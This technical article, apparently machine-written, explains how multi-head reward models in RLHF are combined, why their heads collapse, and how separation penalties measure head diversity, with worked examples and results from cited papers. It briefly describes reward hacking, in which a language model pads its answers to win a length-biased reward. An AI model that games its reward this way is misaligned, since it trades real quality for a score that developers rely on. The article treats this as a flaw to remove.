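# Keeping learned reward components distinct: diversity margins among reward heads in preference learning

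## What are reward heads, and when do two of them count as distinct?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response a numerical score, with higher scores for responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Most reward models compute the score with a single scoring function. Others contain several, known as reward heads, and combine their outputs.

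Several heads are worth having only if they differ. A developer may want one head for each quality that people care about, one for each group of people with different tastes, or a set of heads whose disagreement signals that the score is unreliable. However, heads that learn from the same comparisons tend toward head collapse, where several heads give the same or nearly the same preferences. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that a conventional multi-head design learned components with almost identical behaviour. One remedy is a separation penalty, a term in the training loss that is smaller when heads differ more. Designing or judging such a penalty requires specifying what "differ" means, because heads can easily differ in one sense but not in another.

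### From comparisons to scores

The usual training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the two rewards into a probability:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

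The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the reward difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged, so the labels give information only about differences between scores, not about their absolute level.

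In the standard architecture that Lambert describes, a language model processes the prompt and response together and produces a vector of features (its final hidden state), and a small linear layer converts that vector into one number. The linear layer is the reward head. With several heads on the same features $\phi$, head $k$ computes

$$r_k(x,y) = w_k^\top \phi(x,y),$$

and the heads differ only in their weights $w_k$. Extra heads of this kind cost very little. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten of them on a frozen copy of Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model from Google. Each head has 2,048 weights, which makes 20,480 trainable parameters in a model that takes up 9.34 gigabytes on disk.

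An invented example shows what such heads might learn. Suppose responses differ only in correctness $c$ and length $l$. An annotator sees two responses in random order. Let $\Delta c$ and $\Delta l$ be the first response's correctness and length minus the second's. Both have mean zero and variance one, and they are independent, so the longer response is no more likely to be the more correct one. The annotator's total reward is $c + l$, and the annotator prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(\Delta c + \Delta l)$. (The random order matters because if the preferred response always came first, $\Delta c$ and $\Delta l$ would be slightly negatively correlated, since a response that wins despite being less correct is usually longer.) Where a number below depends on the shape of the distribution, we assume it is normal.

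### Sum, mixture and ensemble

The most direct way to combine heads is a weighted sum of their scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k(x)\, r_k(x,y).$$

The weights may be constant or depend on the prompt. Developers use this form when they want to name the attributes behind a score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a model called ArmoRM with 19 heads for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each head learned to predict ratings of one attribute and was named after it. A small network then learned from preference pairs how to weight the heads for each prompt. The aim was to show how much each attribute contributed to a score. If 40% of a high score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, a developer could see the bias toward length and remove it.

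*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-head model very close to the invented example. Annotators often prefer longer answers, and a language model can exploit this by padding its responses. This is a common case of reward hacking (gaining a high learned reward without the quality that the reward should measure). *ODIN* trains a quality head and a length head on shared features and puts only their sum into the Bradley–Terry loss. Preference labels alone cannot determine how the sum divides between the heads, so *ODIN* adds a loss term that uses each response's token count to push length into the length head and out of the quality head. It then discards the length head before training the language model.

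A mixture averages probabilities where the weighted sum adds scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big).$$

The weights $\pi_k(x)$ are non-negative and add up to one. The assumption is that each comparison comes from one of several hidden reward functions, as it would if annotators belonged to groups with different tastes. This predicts different choices than a weighted sum does. Suppose the first response in a pair scores 2 higher on correctness $c$ and 1 lower on length $l$. If all annotators judge by $c + l$, the total difference is 1 and they choose the first response 73% of the time. If half judge by correctness alone and half by length alone, the first group chooses it 88% of the time and the second 27%, which averages to 57%. A single reward function could match the 57% rate, but it could not represent either group.

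Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested how well a single reward model predicts the choices of the smaller group. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two conflicting tastes and trained the model on the pooled labels. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At a ratio of ten to one, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Because the annotators were simulated and their tastes conflicted by design, these figures show that the effect can occur but do not estimate its size among real annotators. The proposed remedy is to train several reward functions, alternately assigning each annotator to the function that best predicts that annotator's labels and retraining each function on the annotators assigned to it.

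That procedure requires knowing which annotator gave which label. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does not need this information and instead lets the mixture weights depend on the prompt. A small network called a router assigns the weights for each prompt, and the reward heads it weights are called experts. The paper also proves a lower bound on the loss of any single Bradley–Terry model when the population is a mixture. The bound rises with the variance of the groups' preference probabilities, and neither more data nor a larger network can lower it.

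Models can also combine these categories. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* trains its experts with the mixture formula but reports the weighted average of their scores as the final reward. It trains with the mixture because that loss gives each expert its own training signal for each comparison, whereas a loss on the averaged score sends the same signal to every active expert. The two formulas give slightly different preference probabilities. For two equally weighted experts with reward differences of 2 and −1, the training formula gives 57% and the averaged score gives 62%.

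In an ensemble, every head has to predict all the labels by itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r_k),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The purpose is to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, takes the mean of the heads' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as a measure of how little the model knows about a response. Its heads are small neural networks on shared features, and a penalty holds each one near its own random starting point to preserve some variety.

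Heads in an ensemble need a different kind of diversity from heads in the other two combinations. They should agree where the training data determine the answer and diverge on responses unlike any in the training set, so a penalty that pushes them apart on the training pairs is counterproductive. In the example, every head in an ensemble should predict $c + l$. A head that scored only correctness would be useful in a weighted sum, but in an ensemble it would be a bad predictor, because it would order a quarter of all pairs differently from the annotators' total reward.

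### Different numbers, different rankings, different meanings

Two heads can give different scores and still agree on every comparison. Suppose one head scores each response $c + l$ and another scores it $c + l + 10$. The constant cancels from every reward difference, so the two have identical preference probabilities and identical losses. Yet an ensemble of the two would report a spurious standard deviation of about 7.1 for every response. *RewardUQ* guards against this with a penalty that centres the scores around zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step. Multiplying a head's scores by 3 also preserves its ranking of responses, but makes its preferences more confident, so $3(c+l)$ gives a probability of 95% where $c+l$ gives 73%.

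Different rankings are a stronger requirement: on some pairs, one head prefers the first response and the other prefers the second. The correctness head and the length head meet it, since their reward differences are independent and they disagree on half of all pairs. But so do these two heads:

$$r_1 = 1.2\,c + 0.6\,l, \qquad r_2 = -0.2\,c + 0.4\,l.$$

The reward differences of $r_1$ and $r_2$ are uncorrelated, and these heads also disagree on half of all pairs. In the earlier example, where the first response has 2 more units of correctness and 1 less of length, $r_1$ scores the first response higher by 1.8 and $r_2$ scores the second higher by 0.8. The two heads sum to exactly $c + l$, so a weighted sum of them fits the annotators' labels as well as a weighted sum of pure correctness and pure length. Yet neither head measures correctness or length alone. $r_1$ increases with both, while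 $r_2$ increases with length and decreases slightly with correctness. Any test based only on scores and rankings would count the heads as well separated, but deleting $r_2$ to remove the length bias would leave more than half of it in place.

Heads differ in meaning when each tracks a different property that a person can name, and when the name predicts which response in a new pair the head will score higher. Establishing this requires some information about the responses beyond the heads' scores. With routed experts, an expert can also look specialised because of the prompts it receives. An expert that receives all the cooking questions might score the answers just as every other expert would. For this reason, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, object to the common practice of describing an expert by the prompts on which its weight is highest. They propose describing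 it by the pairs in which its contribution to the preferred response differs most from its contribution to the rejected one, which reflects both the routing and the scoring. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* addresses the problem with a two-stage test. It labels each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation examples routed to it most strongly, then checks whether the expert predicts preferences in that category better than the average expert does.

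Heads with different meanings can also produce the same rankings. Each ArmoRM head is named for the attribute whose ratings it was trained on, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the attributes correlated highly with verbosity, and they corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each head. In real data, good qualities tend to occur together. If longer answers were always more correct, a correctness head and a length head would rank every pair alike, and no measurement on those pairs could tell them apart. The invented example avoids this problem only because it makes $c$ and $l$ independent.

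### Two meanings of "margin"

In preference learning, "margin" nearly always refers to the gap between the preferred and the rejected response under one scoring function. Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, the report on Meta's language model of that name, put such a margin into the reward loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big).$$

Their annotators recorded the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, and $m$ was larger for stronger preferences. With this term, a preferred response that leads by $m$ gets the same loss as a tie would without it. The change improved the accuracy of their helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. Meta later removed the term because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), improvements diminished after the data had grown. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding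 the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, also use "reward margin" for the gap that a trained model produces, whether or not the loss included a margin term.

A diversity margin is the amount of difference between two heads beyond which the separation penalty is zero. On the pair used above, the margin in the usual sense is 1, the amount by which the total reward favours the first response. The correctness and length heads have reward differences of 2 and −1 on the same pair, so they are 3 apart, and a diversity margin sets a target for this distance. Neither quantity determines the other. For example, two identical heads can both favour the preferred response by a wide margin while the distance between them is zero. Diversity of heads also differs from diversity of a model's outputs, since a language model trained on very different heads may still write much the same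 answer every time.

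## Why do heads trained on the same preferences become alike?

Why heads become alike depends on how the model combines them. In an ensemble, the loss pushes heads to become alike. In a weighted sum, the loss is the same whether the heads coincide or differ, so the outcome depends on details of the training procedure. In a mixture, the loss can push heads apart, but only very weakly while they are still similar. Heads can also be alike because the qualities they measure occur together in the data, which is harmless.

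### Ensembles: every head has the same optimum

For an ensemble of linear heads on shared features, let $\delta = \phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Head $k$ then has the reward difference $w_k^\top\delta$ and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-w_k^\top \delta})\big].$$

This is the same function for every head. Its second derivatives show how many minima it has:

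$$H(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w^\top\delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(w^\top\delta)\big)\,\delta\delta^\top\big].$$

The factor in front of $\delta\delta^\top$ is always positive. If the training pairs differ in every direction of the feature space, the loss therefore curves upwards everywhere and has at most one minimum, which all heads share. (A minimum exists unless some weight vector orders the training pairs without a single error. In that case the weights grow without limit, but gradient descent still turns every head towards the same direction, and so towards the same rankings.)

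With small steps, training shrinks the gap between two heads, $d = w_1 - w_2$, in every direction that the data cover. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the gap to $(I - \eta \bar{H})\,d$, where $\bar{H}$ is the average of $H$ along the line between the two heads. In the invented example, a pure correctness head and a pure length head would both converge to the annotators' total reward, $c + l$. Near that optimum, each step of size 1 removes about 18% of the remaining gap, so 20 steps leave about 2% of it.

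Differences between heads can survive only in directions that the training pairs do not cover. Suppose no training response contains computer code, and one feature counts lines of code. That feature is zero in every training pair, so the loss does not change its weight, and each head keeps the random value it started with. The heads will then usefully disagree about a new response that contains code. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, would gradually erase this disagreement, but the *RewardUQ* penalty preserves it.

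Training each head on a different random sample of the pairs gives the heads slightly different optima, but these optima converge as the samples grow. The proof covers only linear heads, and heads with hidden layers can reach different solutions, although differing does not lower their loss.

### Weighted sums: the labels fix only the total

In a weighted sum, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two total rewards. Take $K$ heads whose scores the model simply adds, $r = \sum_k r_k$, and add some function $h_k(x,y)$ to each head. Choose these functions so that their sum depends on the prompt alone:

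$$\sum_k h_k(x,y) = b(x).$$

The new difference in total reward is

$$r(x,y^+) + b(x) - r(x,y^-) - b(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

Every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the loss on any dataset. Conversely, because the logistic function is strictly increasing, two models that predict the same probability for every possible pair must have the same difference in total reward for each pair, so their totals can differ only by a function of the prompt. The labels therefore determine the total up to that function, but not how it divides among the heads, even if more pairs of the same kind are collected.

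With ten linear heads of 2,048 weights each, the labels constrain only the sum of the ten weight vectors, which is itself a vector of 2,048 numbers. The other 18,432 degrees of freedom do not affect any prediction.

In the example, the total $c + l$ could come from a correctness head and a length head, or from two identical heads that each score $\tfrac{1}{2}(c+l)$. It could even come from $10c - 9l$ and $-9c + 10l$, two heads with nearly opposite preferences. All these models have the same loss, so the data don't determine whether the heads collapse.

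What tends to produce collapse is the way training reaches a solution. With $W = \sum_k w_k$, the gradient for head $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(W^\top\delta)\big)\,\delta\big].$$

The right-hand side does not contain $k$. Every head takes the same step, and the gap between any two heads stays exactly as large as it was at the start. This is true of plain gradient descent and also of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because its steps depend only on the history of the gradients. But the heads usually start with small weights, and the shared movement soon dwarfs the initial gap. Suppose one head starts as $0.1\,c$ and the other as $0.1\,l$. The total has to grow from $0.1(c+l)$ to $c+l$, and each head contributes half of the increase. They end as

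$$r_1 = 0.55\,c + 0.45\,l, \qquad r_2 = 0.45\,c + 0.55\,l.$$

At the start they disagreed on half of all pairs, and now they disagree on about 6%.

Weight decay makes identical heads the unique optimum. It adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_k \lVert w_k\rVert^2$, and for a fixed total $W$ this sum is smallest when every head equals $W/K$. In the example, the sum is 1 for two identical heads and 2 when one head scores only correctness and the other only length. A developer who adds weight decay to prevent overfitting therefore also pushes the heads toward collapse.

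When the weights depend on the prompt, changes to the heads must cancel under each prompt's own weights. Unrestricted heads can always change in this way, but a linear head applies the same $w_k$ to every prompt, and changes that cancel at a weighting of 50:50 generally do not cancel at 80:20. A fixed router with varied weights can therefore uniquely determine linear heads that constant weights would not. In practice, the router is usually trained with the heads, and its weights may become nearly constant. *ODIN* and ArmoRM avoid the problem because they also train on information beyond the preference labels.

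### Mixtures: similar heads receive similar gradients

A mixture averages the heads' probabilities, so its loss does respond to differences between heads. *MiCRo* is a useful case because its loss contains both a mixture and a term that affects the router. Shen and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k \pi_k(x_i)\,\sigma(\Delta_{k,i}) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k \pi_k(x_i)\log \pi_k(x_i),$$

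where $\Delta_{k,i}$ is head $k$'s reward difference on pair $i$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The first term is small when the mixture gives the observed choices a high probability. The second is smallest when the router gives every head the same weight. Its purpose is to prevent router collapse, in which one head receives nearly every prompt and the others learn nothing.

Uniform routing has a side effect, which follows from the gradient of the first term. For a single pair, the derivative with respect to $\Delta_k$ is

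$$-\rho_k\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_k)\big), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\pi_k\,\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\sigma(\Delta_j)}.$$

The quantity $\rho_k$ is head $k$'s share of the credit for predicting the choice. If the routing weights are uniform and the heads are similar, every share is close to $1/K$, and all heads receive nearly the same gradient. When all heads give the same probabilities, the first term no longer depends on the routing weights, so the second term makes them uniform, and the identical heads stay identical.

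Random initialisation prevents exact equality, so the practical issue is whether a small gap grows. Take two equally weighted heads with reward differences $\Delta + e$ and $\Delta - e$. For small $e$, the mixture predicts

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\Delta+e) + \sigma(\Delta-e)\big] \approx \sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\,\sigma''(\Delta).$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so separating the heads always moves the prediction towards 50%. This lowers the loss only if the merged heads were too confident. If all annotators judge by $c + l$, heads that have both learned $c + l$ are not overconfident, so separating them does not lower the loss. If half of the annotators judge by correctness alone and half by length alone, the best single reward is about $0.45(c+l)$. For the pair used earlier, where the first response has 2 more units of correctness and 1 less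 of length, this reward predicts that 61% of annotators choose the first response, while the true rate is 57%. The merged heads are overconfident on pairs like this one, where the two groups conflict, so separating them lowers the loss.

The pull is weak, however, because it depends on the square of the gap. With $\Delta = 1$ and $e = 1$, the mixture's prediction is 4.1 percentage points lower than a single head's. With $e = 0.5$ it is only 1.1 points lower, and detecting a difference that small takes about 14 times as many comparisons. Refitting the single head's weights could remove part of even that difference. Similar tastes are therefore much harder to separate than opposed ones, whatever the training method.

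Simulations in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) support this. The paper studies language models that choose repeatedly between items such as jokes or moral dilemmas. It explains the choices with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models in which each component assigns its own score to every item, and a noise parameter gives the probability that a choice is a coin flip. To check whether the method can recover the components, Chawla, Thompson and Young generated artificial choices from known components. They varied the number of components (1, 2, 3 or 5), the correlation between the components' scores (0 to 0.8) and the average share of coin flips (5% to 90%), and repeated each combination three times.

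The method recovered the true values in most of these settings. It failed when there were many highly correlated components, and it failed under heavy noise regardless of the number of components. In an example with five components, the estimated scores still had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, but the typical error was 0.31, compared with 0.01 for a single component. Most of the error fell on components with little weight. Chawla and colleagues write that recovery is faithful for up to four components, but their simulations did not include four.

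The study has no router or shared features, and it samples many plausible solutions, whereas reward-model training follows gradients to one. Its failures are therefore better explained by too little information in the comparisons than by an unlucky training run, although such samplers also have trouble converging on mixtures. Reward heads are likely to fall in the difficult regime because good qualities tend to occur together and models often have many heads. *MiCRo*, for example, uses five on one dataset and ten on another.

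The trained *MiCRo* heads show partial separation. Shen and colleagues trained linear heads on a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters and tested each head on several attributes, counting how often it scored the response with the better rating higher. For the five heads trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, the accuracies were:

| Head | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
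|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 72% | 74% | 71% | 83% |
| 2 | 83% | 70% | 74% | 72% | 84% |
| 5 | 81% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 85% |
| 3 | 66% | 61% | 65% | 82% | 93% |
| 4 | 64% | 55% | 57% | 82% | 92% |

The five heads form two groups. Heads 1, 2 and 5 are within 3 points of one another on every attribute, and heads 3 and 4 do better on complexity and verbosity. On the second dataset, two of the ten heads have exactly the same accuracy on three of nine attributes and differ by less than 8 points on the rest. Heads with equal accuracy could still make their mistakes on different pairs, so this does not prove that they are duplicates. But Shen and colleagues report that larger models contain redundant heads, which tend to receive low weights. They suggest merging heads whose predictions correlate highly on held-out data.

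Even so, the mixture separated its heads better than an ensemble did. When Shen and colleagues took the best head for each HelpSteer2 attribute, the mixture averaged 81%, an ensemble 74% and a single-head model 76%. The ensemble's heads did not specialise, as expected from the shared-optimum argument. However, separation was easier than usual because the training pairs came from separate ratings of each attribute, and the researchers removed those on which all attributes agreed. Ordinary preference data contain many such pairs, which do little to separate a mixture's heads.

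### Reward models with a variable for each user

Some models replace a fixed set of heads with a single reward function that takes a description of the user as an extra input. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer this description from a few of the user's comparisons. A network called the encoder reads the comparisons, $D_h$ for user $h$, and produces a normal distribution over a vector $z$. A second network, the decoder, computes the reward $r(x,y,z)$. Each value of $z$ gives a different reward function, so $z$ does the work of choosing among heads. Training maximises

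$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices. The second contains the KL divergence, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$, which measures how much the encoder's output distribution $q$ differs from a standard normal distribution $p$ that is the same for everyone. In language experiments by Poddar and colleagues, the encoder placed users with conflicting tastes in different regions, and the model predicted preferences better than earlier methods did.

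The objective also permits a solution in which $z$ has no effect and all users share a single reward function. If the reward does not depend on $z$, the encoder can minimise the KL term by producing the standard normal distribution for every user. And if $z$ is the same random noise for every user, the decoder predicts best by ignoring it. Each behaviour is therefore optimal given the other, as are identical heads and uniform routing in a mixture. Researchers already knew this problem, called posterior collapse, from other models with the same encoder-decoder design.

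Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Variational Preference Learning collapses on more complex text data. They suggest that human comparisons are noisy and hard to compress into one vector, $z$, which is therefore unreliable early in training, and that the decoder can predict many choices without $z$ because it also receives the full prompt and response. In their collapsed runs, the encoder's output at first carried some information about the user and then drifted to the standard normal distribution.

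To diagnose the problem, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in every pair for each user, creating an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes, and ran the encoder on both versions. A working encoder should produce very different outputs for the two. In a successful run on a simple dataset about pets, the mean of $z$ changed sign after the swap, while its variance stayed the same. In a collapsed run, neither changed, so the encoder's output did not reflect which responses the user had chosen.

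The remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning, turns this pattern into a training target. Let $\mu$ and $\ell$ be the mean and the logarithm of the variance for the real user, and $\mu_{\text{swap}}$ and $\ell_{\text{swap}}$ the same quantities for the reversed one. An extra loss term,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

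is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. Here $\eta$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. The term separates a user from an imaginary opposite, not from other real users, so two people with the same tastes can keep the same $z$. This is an important difference from a penalty that pushes every pair of heads apart.

Two changes to the architecture accompany the loss. The first passes $z$ through a series of learned transformations, so that its distribution can be more complex than a normal one. Information that reverses when the user's choices are reversed controls how far these transformations shift $z$, and information that stays the same controls how much they stretch it. The second lets $z$ rescale and shift the decoder's representation of the prompt and response, so that the influence of $z$ can vary from user to user.

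Kim and Kim tested both methods on simulated users. They took responses that GPT-4 had rated on several qualities and assumed that each user always prefers the response with the higher rating on one quality. One dataset has two types of user (helpfulness and honesty), and the other adds instruction-following and truthfulness. Accuracy is the share of held-out preferences that the model predicts correctly. "Active" is the percentage of dimensions of $z$ whose mean varies noticeably between users, so 0% indicates complete collapse. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the results were:

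| User types | $\beta$ | Variational: accuracy | Variational: active | Swap-guided: accuracy | Swap-guided: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 62.5% | 0% | 63.6% | 92% |
| 2 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| 2 | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 62.5% | 91% | 63.4% | 90% |
| 4 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 57.3% | 0% | 61.9% | 94% |
| 4 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |
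| 4 | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 57.2% | 0% | 62.5% | 86% |

An ordinary model with a single reward, which treats all users alike, reached 62.6% with two types and 57.4% with four. With four types, Variational Preference Learning did no better than this model, and the new method gained about 5 points. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. With two types, however, Variational Preference Learning had 91% active dimensions at the higher values of $\beta$ and still predicted no better than after complete collapse. Its encoder distinguished between users, but the distinctions did not help predict their choices.

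The extra loss term does not account for the gain by itself, since the 8-billion-parameter model still collapsed completely on the four-type data when that term was the only change. The transformations of $z$ alone gave 59.1% accuracy and 11% active dimensions, and adding the loss term raised these to 62.1% and 94%. But the transformations also reached 62.1% accuracy when Kim and Kim replaced the loss term with the rescaling in the decoder. The loss term seems to matter more when labels are unreliable. With a quarter of the labels reversed, removing the rescaling from the smaller model lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 58.1% without causing collapse, but the model collapsed when the loss term was removed as well.

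The benefit is also smaller when each user provides few comparisons. With only two to four comparisons per user, the new method reached 58.1% on the smaller model, about 1 point more than a single reward.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues have since reported, in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), that Variational Preference Learning also collapses in simulated control tasks with large state spaces and long time horizons. They propose a competing method, but their observation shows that the problem is not specific to text.

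*VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) uses the swap-guided loss in a model that infers people's values from survey answers, and tests $z$ more directly than by measuring active dimensions. The test compares predictions based on a person's own $z$ with predictions based on another person's. On answers from US and UK respondents to the World Values Survey, using the person's own $z$ raised accuracy by 8.7 points. The model includes other improvements, so the gain can't all be attributed to the swap-guided loss, but the comparison shows that $z$ carries useful information about the individual. A developer could test a routed mixture similarly by swapping the routing weights of different prompts and checking whether accuracy falls.

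### When similar heads are correct

All the failures so far involve heads that should differ but do not. Heads can also be similar because the attributes they score are correlated. Suppose that longer answers in the invented example tend to be more correct, so that $\Delta c$ and $\Delta l$ have a correlation of 0.8. A perfect correctness head and a perfect length head then disagree on only 20% of pairs. At a correlation of 0.95, they disagree on 10%.

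Shen and colleagues offer this explanation for cases in which one *MiCRo* head is the best on several attributes. It is plausible for their HelpSteer2 heads, since a more correct answer is usually more helpful and a more complex one is usually longer. But the accuracies alone cannot confirm it, because a training procedure that failed to separate helpfulness from correctness would produce the same table.

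Separate ratings for each attribute can show whether heads agree because the attributes usually occur together or because the heads have collapsed. The most informative pairs are those where the ratings clearly conflict, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one. Heads that measure different attributes will disagree on these pairs, while collapsed heads will still agree. Comparing overall rates of agreement is less reliable, because random errors in the ratings make attributes look less related than they are. If the ratings of two attributes favour the same response in 80% of pairs and the heads agree on 99%, the heads have probably lost a real distinction, but rating errors could explain part of the gap.

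Without attribute ratings, the best evidence of a training failure is another model that predicts held-out choices better from the same data. With four types of user, Swap-guided Preference Learning's 5-point gain shows that the comparisons contained information about individual users that the older method missed. With two types, the gain was at most about 1 point. The simulated users may have agreed on most pairs, or both methods may have missed the same differences. Training a separate reward model for each known type would show how much improvement was possible. Where the types are unknown, a developer can follow Chawla and colleagues and generate artificial labels from distinct rewards that are as strongly correlated as the learned heads. If training merges those rewards too, the similarity of the learned heads does not show whether the attributes are correlated.

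The distinction matters because forcing correct heads to be less correlated makes them less accurate. If length and correctness in the example have a correlation of 0.8, a linear head that increases with length and is uncorrelated with correctness must be proportional to $l - 0.8\,c$. This head orders about 30% of pairs differently from length, so a penalty that required uncorrelated heads would replace a perfect length head with a poor one.

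## What should a separation penalty measure?

A separation penalty lowers the loss when some measure of difference between heads rises. Often the easiest way for gradient descent to raise that measure is to add a constant to one head's scores, which doesn't change any preferences. A good measure should therefore ignore changes that don't affect rankings and respond to those that do. Designers can choose among five quantities to measure: raw scores, predicted preference probabilities, reward differences, the heads' weights, and the behaviour that each head would reward.

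### Raw scores

The simplest component distribution is the distribution of one head's scores over a dataset. If the scores of heads $i$ and $j$ are normal with means $\mu_i, \mu_j$ and standard deviations $s_i, s_j$, the KL divergence between the two distributions is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(i \,\Vert\, j) = \ln\frac{s_j}{s_i} + \frac{s_i^2 + (\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}{2 s_j^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

If one head's scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and a second head scores every response 1 higher, the KL divergence between them is 0.5. A shift of 10 raises it to 50, although neither shift changes any preference. Doubling the first head's scores also changes no ranking, but it gives a divergence of about 0.32 or 0.81, depending on the direction, because KL divergence is asymmetric.

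The measure also misses real differences, because a head's score distribution shows how often it gives each score but not which responses receive it. If correctness $c$ and length $l$ have the same normal distribution across responses, the divergence between a correctness head and a length head is zero, although they disagree on half of all pairs. If that distribution has mean zero, the divergence between $c$ and $-c$ is also zero, although they disagree on every pair.

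Comparing the heads response by response, for example with the average of $(r_i(x,y) - r_j(x,y))^2$, catches these cases but still counts constant offsets as diversity. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that offsets of this kind do arise in training. They studied ensembles of neural networks, first on tasks where each network predicts a number. They trained the networks jointly, on the error of the averaged prediction $\bar f$. For $M$ equally weighted networks $f_j$ and a true value $y$, that error splits into two parts:

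$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - \bar f)^2.$$

The last term is the networks' variance around their average. Joint training therefore rewards disagreement among the networks even without a separation penalty. The networks shifted their outputs in opposite directions, which raised the variance without changing the average. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. On four tabular datasets, subtracting each network's constant offset typically removed about half of the measured diversity under fully joint training. Removing some of the networks at test time sharply raised the error, because the remaining networks' errors no longer cancelled.

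Joint training also hurt accuracy on ImageNet, a large image classification dataset. Five jointly trained networks of one common design classified 62.7% of test images correctly, compared with 68.1% for five trained independently. These networks were not reward models, but reward heads in a weighted sum are also trained on their combined output, so one head's errors can offset another's in the same way.

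### Predicted preferences

Converting scores into preference probabilities removes the offsets. If head $i$ gives the first response in a pair the probability $p_i = \sigma(\Delta_i)$, where $\Delta_i$ is its reward difference, the KL divergence between two heads' predictions is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\Vert\, p_j) = p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} + (1-p_i)\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-p_j}.$$

The divergence still depends on the scale of the heads' scores. If two heads give the same response probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 of winning, they agree on the winner but have a divergence of about 0.09. On this pair, one head could be the other with its scores multiplied by 3.4. If two heads instead give the first response probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, they choose different winners, but their divergence is only 0.02. A penalty based on this measure can therefore reward making one of two agreeing heads overconfident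 more than making two heads disagree.

Kim, Shin and Kang (2023), in *Prefer to Classify*, built a penalty on this measure. Their aim was to improve text classifiers, not to align a language model. Alongside the usual category labels, they trained on preference labels that say which of two texts fits a category better, such as which of two positive reviews is more positive. Three small preference heads share the features of a language model with the classifier. Kim and colleagues warn that such heads "easily collapse into identical ones" because of the shared features. For each head $i$ of $T$, they add the term

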